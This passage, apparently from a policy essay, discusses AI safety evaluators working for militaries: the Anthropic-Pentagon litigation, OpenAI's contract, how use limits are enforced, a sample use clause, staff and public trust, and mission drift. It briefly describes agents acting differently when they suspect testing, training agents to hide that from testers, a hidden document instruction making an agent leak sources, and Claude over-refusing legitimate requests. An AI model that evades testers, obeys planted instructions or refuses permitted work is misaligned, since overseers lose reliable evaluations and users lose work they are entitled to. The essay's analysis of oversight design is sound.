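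The law before the appeals court is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI disputes, quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off switch did not persuade the majority either. The Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how it trains them.

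Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Henderson thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because the same sentence of the law mentions sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions. On that reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

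| | Law in the California case (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law in the Washington case (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What kind of interference counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Does an honest company that restricts its own product fit? | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to the majority |
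| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal questions. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and Congress gave their court alone the power to review designations under the broader one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. But Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for unrelated work.

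The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it retaliated against a critic, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Anthropic cited that conflict on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It also argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

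Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They warned that the ruling governs designations nationwide and threatens all defence contractors (Vincent, October 2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

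Until the full court acts, an American supplier that insists on a use limit risks losing other business as well as the contract it is negotiating. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An evaluator that delivers only a written report seems much safer, because the broader law concerns information technology products and a report cannot stop working during a battle. Test software might count as such a product if the military installs it on its own network, so an American evaluator should ask a lawyer before supplying any.

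### Should a supplier have a say at all?

The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks of military AI. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes the more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon, also worries about private companies making decisions in war that are the state's responsibility.

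These are good reasons not to let a company approve operations one at a time. They are weaker reasons to reject a limit that both sides agree on in advance, because the military can buy elsewhere if it finds the limit unacceptable. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but only if they find out, and much of the military's use of AI is secret. A private limit is a poor substitute for a law, but it may be the only limit until a legislature passes one.

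A safety organisation can avoid part of this objection by basing its limits on its evidence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, not from second-guessing how the military runs operations. An evaluator can make that case more convincingly if it has tested an agent for writing briefings but not for choosing targets, because it then has a technical reason to forbid the ministry from citing the test to justify using the agent for targeting.

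### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified use on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the signed text forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits look at least as broad as the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over.

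The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* argues that the deal still permits any use the government considers legal. OpenAI and its critics could both be right if the contract defines the forbidden uses by reference to existing law. A ban on "unlawful surveillance", for instance, would sound like a limit but forbid nothing that an "any lawful use" term allows. The government blacked out too much of the released document for outsiders to settle the question.

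The agreement puts OpenAI's people closer to the military than Anthropic's were. Company engineers help military staff install and use the system, and they may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer there might well notice a forbidden use. A section called "System Oversight" may explain what would happen then, but the government redacted all of it. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that their agreements differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements.

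The most disputed clause concerns how often the model may refuse a request. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". The document is labelled version P00003 of the contract. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with that number.

OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. It says the document is a Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that a few hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version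 and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published both denials and the lawyer's change of position. Releasing the signed text would settle whether OpenAI accepted. The matching section of the 27 February contract has the same heading as the disputed one, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

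The Pentagon has since found more suppliers, making deals with seven companies in May 2026 to use AI on its classified networks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Each new supplier makes it easier for the Pentagon to turn away a company that raises them.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, build it into the system, monitor the system's use, or stop supplying the system. Each method works only if someone can detect a breach and someone can act on it.

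| Method | Who can detect a breach | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The military, and the supplier only if somebody tells it | The supplier, by complaining, suing or ending the contract |
| Technical safeguard | An automatic check, when a user makes the request | The same check, by blocking the request, and the supplier, by training the next version differently |
| Monitoring | Whoever can read the records | Whoever receives a report and has authority over the users |
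| Withdrawal | Nobody, since it only answers a breach that someone has already found | The supplier, if the military still needs it |

Anthropic relied mainly on its contract to limit military use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were "purely contractual", and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran.

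Limits can also be narrower than they sound. The military's use of Claude to rank targets in Iran may not have broken the ban on autonomous warfare, because the Pentagon says people made the final decisions. A safety organisation that objects to any role in targeting would need to state that explicitly in its limits.

Technical safeguards work without anyone's cooperation, but they can't identify the purpose of a request. A request to find links between 500 phone numbers may look the same in a lawful investigation and in a surveillance programme. Safeguards also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court worried about a similar problem in military use, where a model could shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail.

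Misuse is harder to police when it is rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose users make 100,000 requests a day, of which ten are forbidden, and an automatic check catches 90% of the forbidden requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag nine forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. Having people review each alarm for five minutes would take about 84 hours a day, the full working day of ten or eleven staff with security clearances.

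A hidden safeguard may also lead the military to distrust the supplier. Lawfare reports that the government distrusted Anthropic partly over a concern that its products contained undisclosed guardrails. A supplier should therefore tell the military about every restriction and let military staff test them all before anyone relies on the system.

Monitoring doesn't interrupt use because it only keeps a record. The version of Claude for national security users gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores, so only the military could learn from them that it had broken the limits. OpenAI's engineers may be able to see more, but secrecy rules would restrict whom they could tell. An inspector general with access to the records would be a better check, since that official's income doesn't depend on the contract.

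Withdrawal works only if the supplier is hard to replace. Anthropic could refuse to provide new versions, but it could not switch off those the military already had, and the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Anthropic still kept some bargaining power where it had something rare. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, the press reported that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's new model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. A safety organisation gains a similar advantage if few others can run its tests.

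### When the product is a finding

An evaluator that supplies no model has fewer ways to limit what the military does with its work. It can't build a refusal into a report, and the ministry will still know what the report said after the contract ends. The evaluator should publish its findings whenever it can, and once they are published it can't limit who uses them or how. Use limits therefore matter only for unpublished material, such as secret test questions, full transcripts and instructions for making the agent fail.

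The closest thing to a technical safeguard is to give the military less detail. For example, an evaluator can report that a hidden instruction in a document makes the agent leak its sources, without including the exact wording. The ministry can then decide not to deploy the agent, but it can't copy the instruction into an attack on another country's systems. Engineers may need the wording to fix the fault, in which case the evaluator can show it only to the agent's supplier.

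An evaluator also has little chance of monitoring how officials use a report inside a secret building, but it is much more likely to notice when the ministry misuses the evaluator's name. If the minister tells parliament that independent experts have approved a targeting system when the evaluator only tested whether an agent could write briefings, anyone who has read the evaluator's published summary can see that the claim is false.

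A simple calculation shows why this difference matters. A ministry that cares only about costs and benefits will keep to a limit if

d × c > g

where d is the chance that someone discovers a breach, c is the cost to the ministry if they do, and g is what it gains from the breach. Suppose c is 100 and g is 5. If the breach happens in secret and d is 2%, the expected cost is only 2, so the ministry gains by breaking the limit. If it happens in public and d is 90%, the expected cost is 90. An evaluator could try to make up for a low chance of discovery with a higher penalty, but here it would have to raise c above 250, and few ministries would sign such a contract.

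Many officials will keep a promise without weighing whether to break it, and a clear clause helps them explain to colleagues why they can't share a document. But if an evaluator has to give up some limits in negotiations, it should keep the ones it could catch the military breaking.

For the same reason, withdrawal is still useful to an evaluator. Although the evaluator can't take back knowledge it has shared, it can withdraw its endorsement by announcing that a result no longer applies. The ministry could then keep using the agent but could no longer honestly cite the evaluator in the agent's favour.

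### A use clause for the invented evaluator

The invented evaluator is to find out whether a briefing agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Its use clause could read:

1. The ministry may use the evaluator's unpublished results only to decide whether to deploy, correct or withdraw the tested version of the briefing agent.
2. The ministry may not use these results to choose or attack targets, carry out mass surveillance, break into computers or train an AI system to hide its behaviour from testers. This applies even where the law would allow the use.
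3. If anyone changes the agent or gives it a new task, the ministry will tell the evaluator within 14 days. It will not cite the results in support of the changed agent until an independent tester has repeated the test.
4. The ministry may share unpublished results only with the agent's supplier and the offices named in the annex, once they have accepted this clause in writing. It may always give them to courts, inspectors and legislators who can lawfully receive them.
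5. The ministry will record who receives the results and which decisions they inform. Its inspector general will check this record every six months and tell both sides whether anyone has broken the clause. The evaluator may put questions about use to a named official at any time.
6. If anyone breaks the clause, the evaluator may stop work, keep its fee for the work it has done and publish the statement in the annex.
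7. The evaluator has no right to approve or delay an operation, and it will keep no means of altering or disabling the agent.

The last item in the second term comes from the testing itself, because the evaluator has to learn which clues make the agent suspect it is being tested. A developer could use that knowledge to write more realistic tests, or to train an agent to hide its suspicion better. The second use would make every later evaluation less reliable, including the ministry's own.

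The third term is needed because agents can change after testing. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems with or without their help. A military with those rights may change an agent so much within months that the old test report no longer describes it.

The fifth term covers questions because of what happened with the Maduro operation. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and the Pentagon later cited it as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working. If the contract names someone to answer questions, officials have less reason to treat a question as a threat. The seventh term addresses the same fear. The evaluator gives up nothing by agreeing to it, because the evaluator never had control over the agent. The term also answers the complaint that outsiders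 want a veto over military decisions.

The clause leaves a large gap because it limits what the ministry does with the test results but not what it does with the agent. The evaluator could ask the ministry to promise that no one will use the agent's briefings for targeting but, like Anthropic, it could not see whether the ministry kept the promise. It is more honest to assume that some briefings will lead to attacks and to count that harm when deciding whether to take the job.

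If the evaluator works through the civilian institute, it has no contract with the ministry to enforce. The institute's agreement with the ministry would have to include the clause, and the institute would have to promise to pass on any report of a breach.

The ministry may also reply that it accepts only contracts that allow "any lawful use". Hegseth's directive covers contracts through which the Pentagon buys "AI services", and an American evaluator would need to ask officials whether that includes testing. The second term would conflict with such a policy, but the evaluator could keep the third, because a rule about what a test result proves does not restrict military operations. It could then run the test on its own computers and give the ministry only the published report and a pass or fail for each requirement, withholding the transcripts that show how to exploit the agent. If the ministry's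 engineers can't repair a dangerous fault without those transcripts, the evaluator will have to choose between leaving the fault in place and handing over transcripts whose use it cannot control.

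## Keeping the trust of staff, foreign colleagues and the public

A contract can hold a ministry to its promises, but staff, research partners and the public still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. These groups often want different things. If a minister says an evaluator's tests make the country's forces stronger, voters may approve, while a partner abroad whose government fears those forces may stop sharing data.

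### What AI professionals said in 2020

The most detailed survey of how AI professionals feel about military work is now old. Between March and May 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 of them in six American cities, and 160 replied. CSET found that 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, 39% felt neutral and 24% felt negative.

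Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, report the reasons people gave in their own words for and against doing such work. About 65% said the most convincing reason to do it was the chance to do good, often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. The most common objection was worry about doing harm (59%), followed by limits on research, such as not being able to publish.

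Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. The survey described an imaginary contract that the respondent's employer might bid for, and varied what it was for. When the contract was to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 of 21 people (86%) were willing to work on it. With allies involved, 81% were willing. When the contract was for headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, only eight of 19 (42%) were willing. With so few people, the true figure for the headsets could be anywhere from about 20% to 67%, but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to attribute to chance.

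Most people who disliked the battlefield project said they would avoid working on it, and few said they would resign or protest in public. A right to decline such work may therefore satisfy many objectors, although people don't always do what they say they will in surveys.

More than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer and academia to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US military. In a 2018 survey that Aiken and colleagues use for comparison, the American public had more confidence in the military than in any other group except university researchers. A ministry's name on a project may therefore reassure the public but worry the evaluator's own staff.

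Only 4% of the people CSET contacted replied, and those who did may have had unusual views. According to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, the research organisation RAND ran a larger survey soon afterwards, questioning 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Both surveys are too early to show how people feel about the use of AI models in the war with Iran or the Pentagon deals of 2026. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that there is little research, beyond single cases, on whether ethical concerns keep AI companies away from the Pentagon.

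### From Project Maven to the resignations of 2026

Google's staff have twice held large protests against military work, with opposite results. In 2018 the company had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. That year, Microsoft employees also asked their company to drop its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft went ahead and won it.

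Google took its weapons pledge off its public website in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

| Protest | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Petition against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Google did not renew the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, early 2026 | Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
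| Letter against Google's classified deal, April 2026 | Close to 600 Google employees at first, about 1,000 by early May | Google kept the deal |
| Campaign for a union at Google DeepMind in London, from May 2026 | 98% of those who voted in a ballot of one union's members | Staff were still waiting for a formal vote on 1 December |

The figure for the letter supporting Anthropic comes from Fortune (2026). The letter had just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees, when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared. Signatures show how many people object strongly enough to sign, but not what share of staff agree with them.

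*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why Google's employees had less influence in 2026. Layoffs had made them easier to replace, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise in 2018. Rival companies had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's blacklisting had made the risk of refusing clear. But protest can still work elsewhere. According to *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), a workers' campaign helped force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military.

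Some people left instead. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. A Google director followed in June, as Collins reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

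Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to change the deal before leaving. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Turner sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff, but by Turner's account nobody acted on it before Google signed. Turner had also calculated that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but could not ignore losing ten people it found hard to replace. Staff at a 30-person evaluator may have more of this leverage, because almost all of them are hard to replace.

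Secrecy made the dispute at Google worse. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly said that it was negotiating or had signed one. Staff have also objected to a lifelong ban on criticising the company, which Google says it will ease for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An evaluator that asks its testers to sign such a ban would struggle to convince outsiders that those testers can report a bad result.

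### What foreign colleagues have done, and what they might do

Foreign colleagues' opinions matter to almost any evaluator, because most AI research takes place outside its own country. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Of those who named their country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. When asked what worried them most about AI, about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, and only 3% named existential risk. One respondent listed armed forces among the "bad actors". An evaluator that justifies a defence contract by citing the long-term dangers of AI may therefore fail to address its colleagues' concern about who will use the results.

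The clearest documented loss of trust came in 2018, when academics boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018) calls the boycott successful. It also describes a letter, signed by hundreds of academics, that asked Google to leave Project Maven. These protests show that researchers will act together against a colleague's military work. But both were about work much closer to weapons than testing a briefing agent, so they don't show that researchers would do the same over a safety test.

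The Pentagon's funding rules also restrict joint research. A group that takes Pentagon money may have to give up a partner on one of the Pentagon's lists, even if that partner doesn't object to the work.

Other losses are still predictions. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work at the Montreal institute Mila, urge AI researchers to refuse military funding and collaborations whenever they can. They reject the common defence that the money pays only for basic research, because they think it still draws scientists into military work. CSET's respondents were more willing to take Pentagon money if it paid only for basic research. So saying that the money pays only for basic research might reassure an evaluator's staff but fail to persuade a partner in Montreal.

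The two Mila researchers make a strong case that colleagues may object on principle, but they don't report how many have ended a joint project. They also note that Canada plans to increase defence-related research and development by 85%, with AI as a key area, so refusing defence work increasingly means giving up funding. Colleagues who depend on such funds may be slower to condemn an evaluator for taking them.

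A foreign government might also refuse a visa to an evaluator's staff, or forbid its own researchers to meet them. Talks between American and Chinese safety researchers seem especially vulnerable, because officials on either side could treat a participant with a defence contract as an intelligence risk. An evaluator can make this less likely by sending people who have never worked on the contract, and by telling the other side about the contract beforehand. If the other side finds out during the talks, it may reasonably wonder what else the evaluator hasn't disclosed.

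An evaluator also can't expect to tell its staff one thing and its foreign partners another without either noticing, because news of a dispute spreads quickly. On 21 October 2026, the BBC reported the resignations of Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that Google could oversee military uses of its AI. By the next morning, Chinese readers could read about the dispute in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), which included Liguori's claim that Google employees feared retaliation and Google's reply that its policies forbid it.

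### What the public thinks

Recent American polls cover who should limit military AI, but not who should test it. On 25 February 2026 the pollster Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for the think tank ITIF (2026). Of these, 79% wanted a human to always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans. Some 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough. According to ITIF, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even when the government disagrees, and 53% said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

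Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters who should decide when a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes. The company was chosen by 42%, a compromise by 23% and the military by 17%. Given a description of the dispute over Claude, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Pete Hegseth and 21% were unsure.

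These results suggest that many Americans would welcome a test showing whether a military system works, but they don't show that people would believe a test the military had paid for. Anthropic won sympathy by refusing a demand from the Pentagon, so an evaluator who agrees to work for the military may not receive the same sympathy.

Opinion also differs between countries and seems to have changed over time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews earlier surveys, including a 2015 online survey of people around the world in which 67% wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2024 survey in Japan that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology. An evaluator with partners in five countries shouldn't assume that a poll of Americans describes opinion in the other four.

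### Why naming the funder can raise or lower trust

When an evaluator discloses that a ministry paid for a test, readers may trust the result less, because the ministry had an interest in it. They may also trust the evaluator more for telling them. The overall effect depends on what they already suspected.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a reader would give a finding a 90% chance of being right if nobody with an interest had paid for it, and 60% if someone had. The report names no funder, and the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an interested party paid. The reader's trust is then

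0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

Now the evaluator says that the ministry paid. The reader's trust drops to 60%, then gains 10 points for the evaluator's honesty. It ends at 70%, which is lower than before the disclosure. A more suspicious reader, who was already 90% sure that an interested party had paid, started at 63%, and the same disclosure raises that reader's trust to 70%.

Hiding a funder is risky even when an evaluator's readers are trusting, because they may find out later. If their trust would then fall to 30%, secrecy gives a higher average than 70% only if the chance of discovery is below about 22%. Officials, contractors, accountants and the evaluator's own staff all know about a defence contract, so the real chance over several years is probably higher. Secrecy also misleads readers who trust a report only because they don't know a relevant fact, even if they never find out.

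The Pentagon deals of 2026 show that openness can attract more criticism at first. OpenAI published part of its contract and faced customer boycotts and dissent among its staff, and its chief executive apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Legal experts told Nolan that Google's terms appeared weaker, but Google said little and attracted less criticism. OpenAI also signed first, which may explain some of the difference, and Google's silence damaged its own staff's trust.

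CSET tested whether references to national defence and security in its survey invitations were putting people off. It removed them from some invitations and found no clear difference in response rates. But each trial version went to about 300 people and only 3% to 6% answered, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

### Telling people and letting them refuse

An evaluator should announce the work before it starts, while objections can still change the plan. It should tell its staff first, its partners next and the public within a few days, so that nobody close to the project learns of it from the news. The ministry has to agree to this timetable early in negotiations. If it refuses to let the evaluator disclose that the contract exists, the evaluator should decline the work.

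The evaluator should also publish the agreement, or a summary if parts of it must stay secret. A summary can mislead by leaving out an exception. A lawyer who compared the Google and OpenAI deals warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the assurances in the published part. The evaluator's summary should therefore state that no unpublished term weakens the published ones, and someone outside the organisation should read the full contract and confirm this.

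Offering the same test to other countries is the best way to show foreign colleagues that the work does not serve one country alone. The evaluator could give its method to civilian institutes in all its partners' countries on the day the ministry receives it. If export rules prevent it from helping some governments, or it does not want to help others, it should publish a list of those it will serve rather than claim to serve everyone. Some voters at home may dislike their taxes paying for a test that foreigners also receive. The evaluator can answer that a fault in a commercial model endangers people in every country that uses it.

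Staff who stay off the project should not have to give a reason. DeepMind's employees want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that their union campaign covered 1,200 people in London by 1 December. The union says the campaign's supporters have met only administrative "box-ticking", while Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

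A right to decline military work can be worthless in a small organisation. If only one person knows how to write the test, colleagues will press that person to agree. The evaluator should find enough willing people before it signs an agreement, and let them change their minds later.

Asking for opinions and then ignoring them can do more damage than not asking. Turner says that at a February 2026 conference, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI promised its members a poll on whether to support Anthropic. Turner paid $75 to join and vote, but says the association cancelled the poll without telling members and never made a statement. An evaluator that consults its staff should set a date for its answer and publish its reasons, even if it overrules the staff.

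The outside reviewer should be someone critics already respect. The reviewer should have the right to read the contract and all the results, and to publish a short statement every year without the evaluator's approval. A foreign reviewer would reassure partners abroad, but may not be able to get a security clearance. This is less of a problem for the invented evaluator because it writes its test with made-up documents. A reviewer from any of the five countries could probably read everything it produces, but not see what happens when the ministry runs the test.

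### How the invented evaluator can measure trust

Before signing, the invented evaluator can ask its 30 staff a question from *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States. The students chose between four positions on military work: having no concern, refusing only teams that serve the military directly, also refusing teams that might contribute indirectly, or refusing any company with military contracts. They also estimated what most people in their field think, which can reveal whether a group has misjudged its colleagues. The evaluator should have an outsider collect the answers, because a manager could easily guess who wrote them in an office of 30.

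Suppose 12 staff have no concerns about military work, nine would refuse to do it directly, six would also refuse indirect work, and three would refuse to work for any organisation with a military contract. The evaluator can easily find two willing people to design the test, but it may lose three colleagues. Its leaders should discuss that possibility with all the staff, without trying to identify the three.

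The evaluator also consults its partners. It plans to work through the civilian institute, and estimates a 4% chance of losing an important partner by doing so. The plan is worthwhile only if that chance is below 10%, so if these conversations raise the estimate to 12%, the evaluator should change the plan or withdraw. If it withdraws at this stage, it loses little more than the time spent in some meetings.

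If it goes ahead, it should record the same four measures for the year before and the year after the announcement. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Year before | Year after | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners that renew their agreements | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | A partner has lost its own funding |
| Requests for data that partners refuse | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | New privacy rules |
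| Staff who leave | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 | Better pay at AI companies |
| Critics of military AI who cite the evaluator's results | 4 | 4 | Papers written before the announcement |

Every number except the last looks worse, but numbers this small vary a lot by chance. If each employee normally has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, six or more of the 30 will leave in about one year out of 14. A rise in refusals at least as large as this one would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to ask people why they left or refused, preferably through someone outside the organization.

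Citations by critics change slowly but are hard to fake. Someone who opposes military AI but still relies on the evaluator's results presumably thinks they are sound, whereas a friend may cite them out of loyalty. The evaluator should read the citations as well as count them, because a critic may cite a report only to attack it.

The evaluator can also compare the change in its refusal rate with the change at similar evaluators that have no defence contract, using the method from the Pakistani vaccination study. If refusals rose from 10% to 30% at the evaluator and from 10% to 20% elsewhere, the contract would explain about ten of the 20 percentage points. This assumes that the contract did not affect the other evaluators. If it made foreign partners wary of every evaluator from the same country, it also caused part of the rise elsewhere, and the comparison will understate the damage.

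## Noticing drift and deciding to leave

An evaluator can learn that other people trust it less by counting departures, refusals and citations, but it will have more trouble noticing that it has changed. Mandate drift is a gradual change in what an organisation works on, or for whom, without an open decision.

A sensible board could approve every step of the invented evaluator's drift and still end up, five years later, with an organisation it would never have agreed to create. In the first year, the evaluator designs a test for one briefing agent. The ministry then buys a similar agent and asks for the same test, which takes little extra work. Two testers get security clearances because made-up documents no longer reveal the faults that matter. They start writing "operational limitation" instead of "failure" because officers understand the ministry's own term. Some results now depend on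 secret material, so the evaluator publishes fewer of them.

Boards miss drift partly because they compare each contract with the previous year's. Suppose the work through the civilian institute starts at $600,000 a year and grows by 15% each year. No single increase looks alarming, but after five increases the fee is about $1.2 million, more than the $1.1 million the evaluator can safely depend on. The board should compare every new contract with the first one.

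### Psychologists and military interrogations

The fullest record of drift in a research profession concerns the American Psychological Association (APA). After the September 11 attacks, the CIA and the US military used "enhanced" interrogation techniques such as stress positions and sleep deprivation, and psychologists advised interrogators. In 2005 the APA issued ethics guidelines that allowed psychologists to keep advising them. Critics accused the APA of colluding with the government, and in November 2014 its board hired the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate.

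The resulting Hoffman report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), drew on more than 50,000 documents and interviews with 148 people. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to issue loose guidelines that constrained the military no more than its own rules did. They believed the APA officials' main motive was to curry favour with the department.

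Some of the steps they describe had nothing to do with interrogation at the time:

- In the 1990s APA leaders decided that the association had been too hard on members accused of ethics violations. It moved towards education and advice, and disciplinary cases fell sharply.
- In 2002 the APA changed its ethics code so that psychologists could obey a law or an order that conflicted with the code, if they had tried and failed to resolve the conflict. The important changes to the code came before September 2001.
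- In 2004 the APA lifted a ban on military advertising that it had imposed in 1991 over the armed forces' treatment of gay people.
- In early 2005 APA staff proposed ten members for a task force on ethics and national security, four of them from the military or the Defense Department. After two Army psychologists had advised APA officials in private, the selection committee chose six from the department. The chair had no vote, so the department's side had six votes to three.
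- The task force adopted the formula "safe, legal, ethical and effective" from a draft military policy. It rejected a proposal to define forbidden treatment by the Geneva Conventions.
- The task force finished its report on 26 June 2005, after a meeting of two and a half days. Within a week the APA's board declared an emergency and adopted the report by email, although the council that normally sets policy was due to meet about six weeks later.
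- Over the next three years, the APA's ethics director regularly cleared the association's position and public statements with a senior Army psychologist.

The Defense Department had a lot to offer psychologists. It was one of their largest employers, funded millions of dollars of their research, and had run a project that trained some of them to prescribe drugs. Personal ties mattered too. The head of the APA's most influential unit, who took part in the task force's meeting, was married to the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantanamo Bay. Several APA officials knew about this conflict of interest, but none disclosed it.

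Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that APA officials knew about the enhanced interrogation programme, but did find that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more. The 2005 guidelines also contained some real rules. They confirmed that the ethics code applied to national security work, which a CIA psychologist had disputed, and barred psychologists from advising on a detainee's interrogation while also treating that detainee. So a drifting organisation can still point to good rules, and its staff may sincerely believe that those rules are enough.

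### Who disputes the report

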